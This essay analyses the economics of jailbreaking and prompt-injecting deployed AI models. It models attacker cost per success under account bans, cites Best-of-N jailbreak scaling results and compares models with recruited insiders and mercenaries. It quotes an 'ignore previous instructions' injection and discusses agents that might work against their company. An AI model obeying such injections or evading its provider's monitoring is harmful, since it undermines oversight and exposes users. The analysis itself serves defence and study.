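# Attacker economics and deterrence for adversarial attacks on deployed AI models

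## How an attacker decides whether to attack a deployed model

A deployed model is an AI model available to people outside the company that built it, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API) that connects the model to a customer's own software. The provider, the company that runs the service, forbids some uses, such as getting help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Some customers want that help anyway. Attacker economics studies what it costs them to get it, what it is worth to them, and how a provider can change either. Deterrence means getting people who could attack to decide against it.

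### Sessions, accounts and flags

People use a model in sessions, each of which is one conversation. A new session normally starts with no memory of earlier refusals, so someone the model has refused nine times can open a tenth conversation and look like any other user. The account persists across sessions. It includes an e-mail address, a payment method and, for API customers, a key, which is a secret string the provider uses to identify whom to bill. A provider can limit, watch and close accounts, but it can do this to a person only if it knows which accounts are theirs.

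A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its provider has tried to make it refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a field of misuse, so whoever finds it can reuse it. Jailbreakers do not always mean harm. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes how a social media user who suspects that a hostile account is a bot could try to make it break character and reveal that it is a bot.

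In a prompt injection, a third party misdirects someone else's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks for its user) by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) similarly distinguishes jailbreaks, where the adversary is the user and it is often unclear who the victim is, from attacks in which an outsider sets out to harm the user. A provider can close a jailbreaker's account, but someone who hides instructions in a web page may not have one, so a calculation based on account bans fits jailbreaks much better than injections.

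Besides training a model to refuse, a provider can add classifiers, which are separate programs that check inputs or outputs for forbidden content. A flag records that a classifier rated an exchange as suspicious. The provider may then do nothing, block the answer, have a human investigate, or ban the account. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation. It also blocks some forbidden requests to its most capable models as they arrive.

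### What attackers want and what they can lose

Hobbyists jailbreak models out of curiosity, for status among other hobbyists, or because a refusal annoyed them. There are many of them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. A hobbyist who gets caught loses an account and perhaps an evening's work. The damage comes mostly from sharing, since other people can use a jailbreak that someone posts for fun without having to find it themselves.

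Criminals want money, and they treat access to a model as a business expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real human company but used over 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In another, members of an extortion ring stole a victim's API key and used it to attack other victims for about three weeks, presumably at the owner's expense. Some criminals may buy jailbreaks instead of finding their own, and *Beware EviLLM* mentions in passing a trade in jailbreaking as a service. A seller can spread the cost of finding one jailbreak over many buyers. Criminals can lose accounts, servers and in principle their liberty, though the risk of prison depends a good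 deal on where they live.

Would-be terrorists differ from other attackers in that they are few, one good answer might be all they need, and they may value it more than any amount a provider could charge. They also have the most to lose from being noticed, because a flag that reaches the police can end the plot as well as the account. Anthropic built its biological classifiers with roughly this kind of attacker in mind, to keep novices from getting information that would put known catastrophic weapons within their reach.

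States want intelligence, influence and research. One operator in Anthropic's report, a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reports a case at a second provider, in which the operators used VPNs to hide their location. A biologist planning work on an avian influenza virus, in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, reached it through American servers under an automatically generated user name. An intelligence officer who stays in their own country has little to fear from a foreign company's ban or a foreign prosecutor, but exposure is a risk. Anthropic observes that such users inadvertently disclose secrets as they work, and it shares intelligence with the authorities.

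Rival developers want large numbers of answers for distillation, the training of one model on another's output. This is a normal technique unless a developer uses it covertly on a competitor's product. The largest such campaign Anthropic has measured involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved their traffic to a second one, since an attacker operating at that scale can buy replacements for banned accounts.

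Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to the risk they pose. They scored each banned account for risk, and technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Their sample includes only people who were caught and left enough detail to study, so the most skilled attackers may be missing. Even so, what an attacker stands to gain and lose seems a better starting point than skill.

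### Crime as a calculation

The standard account of such a calculation is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974; first published 1968). Becker, an economist, argued that a person commits an offence if the utility they expect from it (its worth to them, all things considered) exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He used no special theory of the criminal mind, and held that some people become criminals and others do not "because their benefits and costs differ".

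Let *Y* be what the offence brings in, *f* the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and *q* the chance of conviction. (Becker's own letter for that chance is *p*, which is needed here for something else.) With *U* for utility, the expected utility of the offence is

*EU = q·U(Y − f) + (1 − q)·U(Y)*

With probability *q* the offender is punished and keeps the proceeds, *Y*, minus the punishment. Otherwise the offender keeps all of *Y*. Becker includes psychic income in *Y* as well as money, so the formula also covers the hobbyist. The comparison with other uses of one's time matters just as much for attacks on AI models, because an attacker could turn to another provider's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring its use.

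Raising either *q* or *f* makes the offence less attractive, but which matters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both come to $100 on average. Someone indifferent to risk treats them alike, someone who dislikes risk is deterred more by the larger, rarer fine, and someone who likes risk is deterred more by the smaller, likelier one. Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to think certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and concluded that, if they are right, offenders on the whole like risk.

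Catching offenders costs money, but raising the fine costs very little. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. A model provider can't do this because, on its own authority, it can at most close an account and refuse the customer another. Unless a court or the police get involved, the punishment *f* stays low, and the provider has to rely on raising the chance of detection and making the attack itself harder.

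Becker wanted to minimise the total of the damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, so he did not assume that the right number of offences is zero. A provider faces a similar trade-off. Monitoring takes staff and computing power, and each time the provider tightens its rules for bans, it will catch some customers who did nothing wrong.

### Denial and punishment

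Scholars of military strategy group these considerations differently. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe that it will cost them more than they gain. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed or too expensive, while deterrence by punishment relies on the prospect of consequences for the attacker. In terms of expected value, a threat of denial lowers the benefits of defiance and a threat of punishment raises its costs (Schaub, 2009).

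Deterrence by punishment requires the defender to know who attacked, or at least to make the attacker fear that it does. Denial works even against unidentified attackers, in Nye's account partly by using up their time and resources. In his view, good defences can eliminate most attacks by unsophisticated users, but some attacks by the military and intelligence agencies of major powers will get through most defences.

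A ban has elements of both. It denies the attacker access and destroys an account they paid for. That loss amounts to a small fine, which the provider can impose without identifying the attacker. The size of the fine depends on the price of a new account.

### What a success costs

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the attempts before it, and that nobody is watching. All of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

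*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If *p* = 0.5%, the model withstands 99.5% of attempts. But an attacker who makes 139 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 1,000 has a 99.3% chance. When attempts are unlimited, a low success rate only increases the number an attacker is likely to need.

Published tests often leave that price out. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of forbidden requests on which an attack works. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses the second meaning, running each attack once per request, and notes that the rate ignores how many queries a success took. Its replacement metric gives successes that took more steps a lower score, but every success still earns at least 0.8 of a point. *TRACE* (2026) is more useful for economics because it divides the attacker's average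 spending per target by the success rate to get a cost per success. If every query costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the cost per success is *c/p*.

Now let the provider watch. Each attempt ends in one of three ways: it succeeds, with probability *p*; it gets the account banned, with probability *d*; or nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Only the first two settle the account's fate, so the chance that one account succeeds before its ban is the share of success among those two outcomes:

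*p/(p + d)*

With *p* at 0.5% and *d* at 20%, that is about 2.4%, or one account in 41, and the average account lasts about five attempts. If attackers couldn't replace accounts, those odds would largely settle whether to attack. Since they usually can, the decision depends on how much money they expect to spend, and how much risk they expect to take, before an attack first works. That total is the cost per success, and it has three parts.

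If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. At a cost of *c* per attempt, the queries cost *c/p* on average. Bans don't change this part of the cost because they only spread the same attempts over more accounts.

The attacker also has to buy accounts, at a price of *a* each. Over 1/*p* attempts, each with a chance *d* of a ban, the attacker can expect *d/p* bans. The attacker needs one account to start and a replacement after each ban, so the expected cost of accounts is *a*(1 + *d/p*).

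Last, the penalty. Suppose that a ban leads with chance *s* to something worse, such as a prosecution, which the attacker would pay *S* to avoid. Each ban then carries an expected penalty of *sS*, and *d/p* bans carry (*d/p*)*sS*. Altogether:

*expected cost per success = c/p + a(1 + d/p) + (d/p)sS*

A risk-neutral attacker who reasons as Becker assumed will attack if a success is worth more than the expected cost of achieving it and no alternative has a higher expected net return.

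In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a query costs five cents, *p* is 0.5%, *d* is 20% if the provider bans accounts, and a ban is the only penalty. The attacker needs 200 attempts on average, which cost $10. If the provider bans accounts, the attacker is banned 40 times on average and needs 41 accounts.

| Invented case | Queries | Accounts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
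| No bans, $5 accounts | $10 | 1 × $5 | $15 |
| Bans, $5 accounts | $10 | 41 × $5 | $215 |
| Bans, 10-cent accounts | $10 | 41 × $0.10 | about $14 |
| Bans, $200 accounts | $10 | 41 × $200 | $8,210 |

The attacker's cost varies almost six-hundredfold across the last three rows, even though the provider's classifier is equally good in all of them. When accounts cost ten cents, the bans achieve almost nothing, and the attacker pays slightly less than in the first row, where there were no bans but the single account cost $5. Detection and account price multiply each other, so improving one does little while the other is close to zero. Doubling the ban rate to 40% adds $200 to the attacker's cost when accounts cost $5, but only $4 when they cost ten cents.

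Lowering *p* has no such dependence. Halve it, and every part of the cost doubles except the price of the first account.

A penalty raises the attacker's expected cost much as a higher account price does. If one ban in 10,000 led to a penalty equivalent to losing $50,000, the expected penalty would be $5 per ban, and the cost in the second row would rise from $215 to $415. The provider could add about the same $200 by doubling the price of an account to $10. This calculation can't show whether real attackers would respond to a remote chance of a severe penalty as they would to an extra $5 per account.

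These figures are averages, and actual outcomes vary widely. An attacker in the second row who buys and uses up 41 accounts still has about a 36% chance of never succeeding.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose that a jailbreak works 1% of the time on half of all forbidden requests and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a single request now has about a 50% chance of success, instead of the 99.3% the formula gives. If the request is in the half that never works, the attacker will fail no matter how much they spend. The formula also wrongly assumes that accounts are banned one at a time. Anthropic's action against the Alibaba-linked operators removed a whole pool at once, and a mass ban of that kind includes accounts that the attacker has paid for and barely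 used.

The more serious omission is probably that attackers learn. Anthropic describes a rival lab that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The great majority failed, but the lab then used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. For an attacker like this, *p* is tiny during the search and large afterwards, so no single value describes both. In the invented example, a first success costs $215. If it produced a universal jailbreak that worked on each of the next 999 uses, at five cents each and without a ban, the average cost would drop to about 26 cents. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore prices the search separately. It estimates what a budget-conscious attacker would pay to find a reusable jailbreak by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried and the number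 of attempts per candidate. Providers learn too, and when they notice and block a jailbreak, the attacker has less time to recover the cost of finding it.

Some attackers are not deterred by the money or effort an attack takes. Someone with a stolen API key pays nothing for queries, because the key's owner gets the bill. A hobbyist may enjoy the 200 attempts, in which case the effort is a benefit. A state agency with a fixed budget and an order to carry out may hardly notice the difference between $215 and $8,210, and neither price will deter a would-be terrorist who thinks the cause is worth dying for. Such attackers can still run out of accounts, time or luck, so denial has some effect on them even when the price does not.

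## How attacking a model differs from corrupting an insider or relying on mercenaries

An attacker can also bribe an employee to hand over a company's secrets or pay a hacker to break into its network. Employers, banks and courts have dealt with such people for much longer than anyone has dealt with jailbreaks, and some of their methods carry over to models. But the older methods depend heavily on people remembering who approached them and having something to lose, neither of which is true of a model in a fresh session.

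### Volunteers and recruits

An insider is someone who harms an organisation they have authorised access to. Some insiders act on their own initiative, while others act because an outsider persuaded, paid or frightened them into it. Recruited insiders resemble a jailbroken model, because in both cases an outsider got a trusted agent to do something forbidden.

Spies are the best-documented insiders. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) uses published sources to cover 209 Americans who committed espionage or a related offence, such as leaking secrets or breaking export controls. She could determine how 66 of those who began in 1990 or later got started. Of these, 39 (59%) volunteered and 27 (41%) were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27, and friends and relatives recruited the other 11, drawing on trust that a stranger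 would not have had.

Recruited insiders are less common in ordinary business crime. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers roughly 1,100 American cases of insider fraud, sabotage, theft and misuse collected by CERT, a security centre within the institute. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders (14.0%). Of all the insiders, 238 worked with an outsider, including at least 81 whom no outsider had recruited or induced.

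The gap between 41% and 14% is probably because a spy needs someone to spy for, while an embezzler can work alone. Recruited insiders can still do a lot of damage. An earlier Software Engineering Institute report (2012) covers 24 cases with ties to organised crime, in which outsiders had usually recruited people in junior jobs and the average loss was over $3 million.

Findings about insiders' motives depend on which cases are studied. Money was the only or main motive for 37% of Herbig's spies since 1990, and loyalty to another country or cause for 35%. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 15%. In the 1980s, money alone accounted for 63%. An early CERT study of 49 attacks between 1996 and 2002 pointed to revenge instead. But the security technologist Bruce Schneier observed in *Insider Threats* (2005) that it covered attacks on information systems, which are mostly destructive, and seemed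 to leave out embezzlement.

An outsider can't exploit any of these motives in a model, which has no debts and no grudge against a manager. This helps providers in one respect, but it also spares the attacker the work of finding an employee who is in debt or resentful and winning that person over.

Winning over an insider can take years. Herbig describes Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who gathered information for a contact in the Chinese government. In the late 1990s Kuo met James Fondren, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, through their country club, and proposed that Fondren write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, supposedly an academic. Kuo passed on payments of $800 to $1,500 for them. In 2001 Fondren took a government job that restored his Top Secret clearance, and some of his later papers contained classified information. Fondren had written 30 papers by 2008, and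 Kuo seems never to have had to make a blunt proposal to a stranger.

### How insiders get caught

Surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the detection methods that Herbig found in public sources, although the authorities often keep their methods secret. Of the 67 spies in her most recent group, 19 failed to pass on any information. Among spies who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began in 1990 or later.

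Insiders who look for a buyer risk selling to the police. Brian Orr, a former computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, sold two thumb drives of sensitive data for $5,000 to someone he believed represented China. The buyer worked for the FBI, and Orr went to prison for 37 months.

Fraud inside companies takes longer to detect. In *Insider Threat Study* (2012), Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues examined 67 cases of insider fraud, mostly at American financial firms. Victims took almost 32 months on average to notice. Audits uncovered 41% of the frauds, while software is known to have helped uncover only 6%. Employees detected the fraud in 54% of cases and customers in 30%. In an earlier study they cite, of 23 incidents in banking and finance, someone else knew what the insider was doing, before or during the act, 85% of the time, though evidently many of those people did not report it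 right away.

Those who are caught and convicted face heavy penalties. The fraudsters received an average of 2.3 years in jail, followed by 3.2 years of supervised release. Of the 66 recent spies whose sentences Herbig could establish, 63 went to prison, 28 of them for less than five years and four for life. Yet of the 50 recent spies whose earnings she could work out, 34 earned nothing, in many cases because the authorities caught them before they were paid or because they had never asked for money.

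Case collections don't show what proportion of insiders get away with it. CERT's collection has grown to over 3,000 cases, and according to the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), every one ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. This excludes insiders who were never detected and the many whom employers quietly let go. Cummings and colleagues list reasons for not prosecuting, including small losses, mild sentences and the embarrassment of a trial. The collections therefore establish that a convicted insider usually loses far more than a jailbreaker who loses an account, but not how likely an insider is to be convicted.

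### Why a recruiter gets so few attempts

An employee can report an approach, and can remember it for years if they don't. Suppose that each approach has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of being reported, and that the first report finishes the recruiter, because investigators now have a name and a face. In the other 79% of cases the employee says no and tells nobody. The formula for an account that lasts until its first ban applies here as well, and gives the recruiter's chance of ever succeeding as

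*1% / (1% + 20%) = 4.8%*

Someone else attacks a model with the same 1% chance of success per attempt, but nobody is watching and they make 300 attempts. Their chance of at least one success is

*1 − 0.99^300 = 95%*

In this example, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whether the target is the employee or the model. The recruiter does much worse than the model's attacker because a success or a report ends the recruiting after fewer than five approaches on average. An attacker limited to five attempts on the model would have a 4.9% chance of success, almost the same as the recruiter's.

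So the employer in the example is safe mainly because employees report 20% of approaches. If they reported only 2%, the recruiter would succeed a third of the time. A model provider could match the 20% rate by banning the account after one attempt in five, which would give each account the same 4.8% chance of success. But 300 attempts would then lead to about 60 bans, and an attacker can buy 61 accounts much more easily than a recruiter can find 61 people willing to approach employees.

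These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, because there is no case to study when an employee declines an offer and tells no one. The example also underestimates good recruiters. Someone like Kuo picks a promising target and asks for something harmless first, which raises the chance of success and gives the target little to report.

People who try to corrupt insiders have also become harder to stop. In 2021 extortionists offered employees 40% of a presumed $2.5 million ransom to install a program called DemonWare on their employer's computers. Someone who emails such offers from a disposable address loses little when an employee reports one. They can simply write to another employee or company, which puts them in a position closer to a jailbreaker's. Ordinary recruiters are limited by the need to show up in person, or at least to use an identity that took time to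 build.

### Mercenaries

Employers often worry about contractors. CERT reported in 2010 that contractors and temporary staff had committed 34 of the more than 300 insider crimes it had collected. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of the workers were contractors, and a list of crimes doesn't include that number.

Mercenaries are an extreme case, because pay is their only tie to the client. Companies in the business dislike the word. Modern definitions, according to *PMFs as Ineffective, Unethical Counterinsurgents*, distinguish private military companies from private security companies, and both from mercenaries in the old sense of soldiers for hire. The client has much the same problem with all three, because it pays for violence, or for the ability to use it, but is usually absent when the violence happens.

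A contract can address this by tying pay to conduct. The political scientist Benjamin Tkach tested how much that matters in *Private military and security companies, contract structure, market competition, and violence in Iraq* (2019). Security firms want profits, while their clients want the most service for the least money. Tkach found that firms whose contracts lacked performance incentives increased the likelihood of violence, even when they had competitors who could replace them. Firms without competitors had a similar but smaller effect. These results may partly reflect clients giving certain firms and contracts the most dangerous work, but they suggest that the threat of replacement is a poor substitute for performance incentives.

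A client also has to find out how its contractor behaves. Tkach's second study, *Private military and security companies, corporate structure, and levels of violence in Iraq* (2020), examines civilian casualties from 2004 to 2007. It argues that a firm's ownership affects how much a client can learn, because publicly traded and closely held firms disclose different amounts of information. Clients also don't always use the tools they have. The legal scholar Valentina Calderai (2010) surveyed contracts that the US government signed early in the occupation of Iraq and found that they included none of the provisions contract law offers to make contractors more likely to comply with international law.

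Blackwater, an American security company, shows how all of these restraints can fail together. It was privately owned and came to Iraq in 2003 on a $27 million contract to guard the head of the occupation authority. Volker Franke notes that no other company got to bid. On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards escorting a State Department convoy opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad traffic circle, and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. FBI investigators concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified.

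Iraq could not prosecute the guards, because an order of the occupation authority had given foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi courts. Prosecuting them in the United States was also difficult, because the main US law on crimes by contractors abroad applied to those supporting the Defense Department's mission, and these men worked for the State Department. In 2009 a judge threw out the case because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards gave to State Department investigators, who had first promised not to use the statements in a prosecution. An appeals court revived the case in 2011.

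In 2014, seven years after the shooting, a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of voluntary manslaughter. Slatten got life in prison and the others 30 years each. An appeals court then ordered a new trial for Slatten and shorter sentences for the other three. Slatten's first retrial ended in a mistrial in 2018 because the jury could not agree, but another jury convicted him of murder that December. In 2019 the court gave him another life sentence and the others between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

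Blackwater fared better than its guards. It lost its State Department work in Iraq in 2009, but by then it had renamed itself Xe, and it later became Academi. It kept winning government contracts. A jailbreaker who opens a new account after a ban does something similar at lower cost.

Hackers for hire put another layer of people between the client and the crime. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, took over $4.8 million from clients in just under five years and had hackers in India break into their targets' email accounts. The targets included climate campaigners and critics of the German payments company Wirecard. US agents arrested Azari in 2019, he pleaded guilty in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison in 2023. Prosecutors had not charged any of his clients by then. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab traced the attacks on the climate campaigners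 to BellTroX, a company in Delhi. American prosecutors had indicted its director over a similar scheme in 2015, and he was still its director in 2020.

### Memory, blame and records

Seen from the position of someone who wants a forbidden thing done, the three routes compare as follows.

| | Recruiting an insider | Hiring mercenaries | Attacking a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Few, since one report can end them | Few, since each means a negotiation | Many, if accounts are cheap |
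| Memory | The employee can report the approach years later | The hired person can testify against the client | A new session normally starts blank |
| Who bears the consequences | Mostly the insider | Mostly the hired person or the middleman | The account holder, if anyone |
| Can anyone punish the agent? | Yes, by dismissal or prison | Yes, where a court has the power and the will | No, though the provider can retrain or withdraw it |
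| What gets recorded | Little, until an audit or a witness | Contracts and payments, less often the act | Every exchange, if the provider logs it |

People who witness an insider's conduct can expose it years later. Hassan Abujihaad, an American sailor, corresponded by e-mail with a jihadist website in London, where British police later found a classified plan of his battle group's movements. In 2004, when Abujihaad heard that the website's founder had been arrested, he said the arrest must be about him, and he soon began destroying his videos and deleting his e-mails. His roommate saw this and described it to investigators two years later, after being arrested himself over a planned attack on a shopping mall. Abujihaad received a ten-year sentence. A model has no acquaintances who might later report what they saw, and what happened in one session normally doesn't come up in another unless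 the provider looks for it.

An employee who takes a bribe also risks losing a career and perhaps going to prison, so laws against taking bribes protect the employer even when nobody knows who the briber is. A model provider lacks this protection. Fining a model is meaningless, and although retraining may well change its behaviour, the prospect of retraining may not deter it. Any deterrent has to work on the attacker, who is the hardest party to identify.

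The provider has the advantage of better records. Kuo's conversations with Fondren took place over golf and on a boat trip, and investigators had to piece the story together afterwards. At Nisour Square the guards and the Iraqi witnesses disagreed about who had fired first, and within weeks the State Department ordered cameras for Blackwater's vehicles. A provider has the whole conversation because the attack passes through its computers. It can log each attempt and work out later what the attacker was after. The log can include failed attempts, whereas an employer hardly ever learns of the approaches its staff turned down.

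### One flaw in every copy

In a company with 1,000 employees, a certain bribe might tempt only about ten, and the briber doesn't know which ten. By contrast, a provider might run 1,000 copies of one model, and a jailbreak that works reliably on one copy will work on the rest. An attacker can therefore take their time finding a jailbreak on any copy and then use it on all of them.

Repairs spread in the same way. A provider that finds a way to block a jailbreak can apply it to every copy it runs, perhaps within hours, though not to copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. An employer can't make its whole staff immune to bribes by retraining one person, and security training works better on some employees than on others. The provider's advantage seems real, but it depends on hearing about the jailbreak. An attacker who uses one quietly and sparingly may be able to keep using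 it for months, like the fraudsters who took a little at a time. In the study by Cummings and colleagues, frauds that lasted 32 months or more cost the victim about $479,000 on average, compared with $383,000 for shorter ones.

Because a fix to a shared model reaches every customer, it can also restrict something they value, such as the model's willingness to discuss chemistry. By contrast, an employer that dismisses one corrupt chemist still has its other chemists.

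### Treating a model as an insider

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes between outsider and insider threats in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025). Companies protect themselves from outsiders with fixed, automatic rules. For example, nothing a user types into a Facebook post should let them read a stranger's messages, and no employee has to make a judgement to enforce this. Engineers need much wider access than users do, so companies rely on human oversight, such as having a second engineer review code or approve sensitive commands. Companies can afford this labour because there are far fewer engineers than users, and because an engineer caught testing the defences may be fired or arrested and so can't keep trying.

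Shlegeris thinks AI agents working inside a company combine the difficult parts of both. They need an insider's broad access to do their jobs, and they outnumber the people who might check on them. He thinks security staff at AI companies tend to plan for these agents as if they were outsiders.

Shlegeris is concerned with agents that might work against the company of their own accord, but the argument is also relevant to prompt injection. An attacker who misdirects an agent from outside can use whatever access the agent has, and can practise on other copies beforehand.

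One reader of the essay doubted that agents need such broad access. A company could have one agent write code, a second review it, and a third handle sensitive data, much as it already divides those jobs among its staff. Another reader answered that the separation works with people partly because they have different interests. An accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their employer, but it would be much easier if they shared a brain. Another pointed out that a company can fire one bad developer in a hundred and lose only 1% of its developers, but if a hundred agents run on the same model, any remedy for one affects them all. Separating the jobs still limits how much a single hijacked agent can reach, but the agent that reviews the code may fall for the same trick as the one that wrote it.

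Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that AI specialists should learn from personnel security, the practice of keeping staff trustworthy. Martin once headed the British agency that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if one replaces "person" with "entity". Organisations check people before trusting them and watch them afterwards, and Martin and Mercer look for ways to do the same with models. A model's published documentation could serve as its CV, an official body could keep something like a criminal record for models, and models from different vendors could check one another's work, as colleagues do.

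They acknowledge that parts of the comparison are loose. None of the usual checks on a job applicant, such as identity documents or past convictions, has a direct equivalent for a model. Nobody has settled whether an AI can be accountable for anything, and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders flimsy. A tester can question a model endlessly, which they consider an advantage over testing people, but an attacker can do the same.

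Martin and Mercer describe how organisations deter potential insiders by making them feel likely to be caught. For AI, they suggest aiming the message at outsiders, to convince them that any attempt to manipulate a model will fail and be detected. Outsiders seem the right audience, but an anonymous jailbreaker can test that claim at little personal risk, whereas an insider's employer already knows who they are.

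Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model with access to classified government networks poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human employee. They want the US government to test such models adversarially, monitor them continuously and be ready to revoke their access. The comparison with an employee suits the damage a model could do better than it suits the remedies. Revoking an analyst's clearance affects one known person, but when an outsider misdirects one copy of a model into leaking a document, officials have to decide whether to revoke access for that copy, which may achieve very little, or for the model in every office that relies on it.

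### Whether models are easier to fool

Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan think models are much easier to fool than people, which would make unlimited attempts matter more. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), they imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would hand over the money. People have instincts about what is normal and experience in judging whom to trust, and their workplaces give them procedures to follow and someone to ask. They weigh who is making a request and whether it suits the situation, and they stop to reconsider when something feels off.

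On this account, a language model reduces all that context to similarities between pieces of text. Its developers also trained it to answer where a worker might ask the boss, and to please whoever is asking. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a young child.

They support this claim about how often a trick works with examples, such as a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, but they report no experiment that tries the same tricks on people and on models. They also give a counterexample. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. By most accounts there were about 70 such calls in some 30 states over roughly ten years, each to a restaurant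 where the staff had not heard the story before.

Part of models' apparent gullibility may come from the number of attempts attackers get. If one restaurant worker in 1,000 would fall for a given story and hand over the cash in the drawer, a con artist who could try it on 3,000 of them without anyone raising the alarm would have a 95% chance of getting the money at least once. That wouldn't show that restaurant workers in general are gullible. People who attack models often get that many attempts, and then publish the ones that worked. A fair comparison between models and people would have to count the failures too.

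A blog reader who commented on the essay said that as models become more like people, attackers may turn to the stories that work on people, such as having lost a password with a report due in the morning. Better judgement in models would then change which tricks work, but some would still work.

Schneier and Raghavan think some of the weakness can be fixed. They write that overconfidence and eagerness to please result from training, and that a company could train a drive-through agent narrowly on food orders and have it pass anything else to a manager. That would slow the service a little, but it would also put a person back into the exchange, and a manager will become suspicious of repeated requests for the cash drawer in one evening.

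## Estimating what a successful attack costs

The invented examples so far used a fixed chance *p* that an attempt works. For a real model, an evaluator has to measure that chance, which varies widely across forbidden requests and attackers. Estimating a price from these measurements also requires assumptions about how attackers search and what counts as a success.

### How success grows with attempts

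The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which tested an automated attack that repeats a forbidden request with random variations until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The researchers used 159 requests and checked by hand every answer that their grading program marked as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was made once, without variation. With the attack, more attempts raised both the success rate and the cost.

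| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% for $9 | 41% for $14 | 11% for $34 |
| 1,000 | 74% for $87 | 63% for $135 | 30% for $343 |
| 10,000 | 89% for $866 | 78% for $1,352 | 50% for $3,428 |

Hughes and colleagues call these total costs but don't say whether they cover one request or all 159. All 159 seems more likely. Attacking Gemini Flash cost almost seven times as much as attacking GPT-4o-mini with the same number of attempts allowed, although grading the answers made up 95% of the cost for both. That would make sense if more of the requests needed further attempts on Gemini Flash. If the costs do cover all 159, the $9 spent on GPT-4o produced harmful answers to about 78 requests, at 11 cents each.

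The results roughly followed a power law. If *ASR* is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded after *N* attempts each, then

*−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)*

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The left side is close to the share of requests still holding out once most have fallen. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halved it. If that continued, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests. An attacker who pays ten times as much therefore gets a smaller and smaller improvement. Hughes and colleagues also used the law for forecasting. From the first 1,000 attempts with text they predicted the result after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they guessed too low for the models that gave way most.

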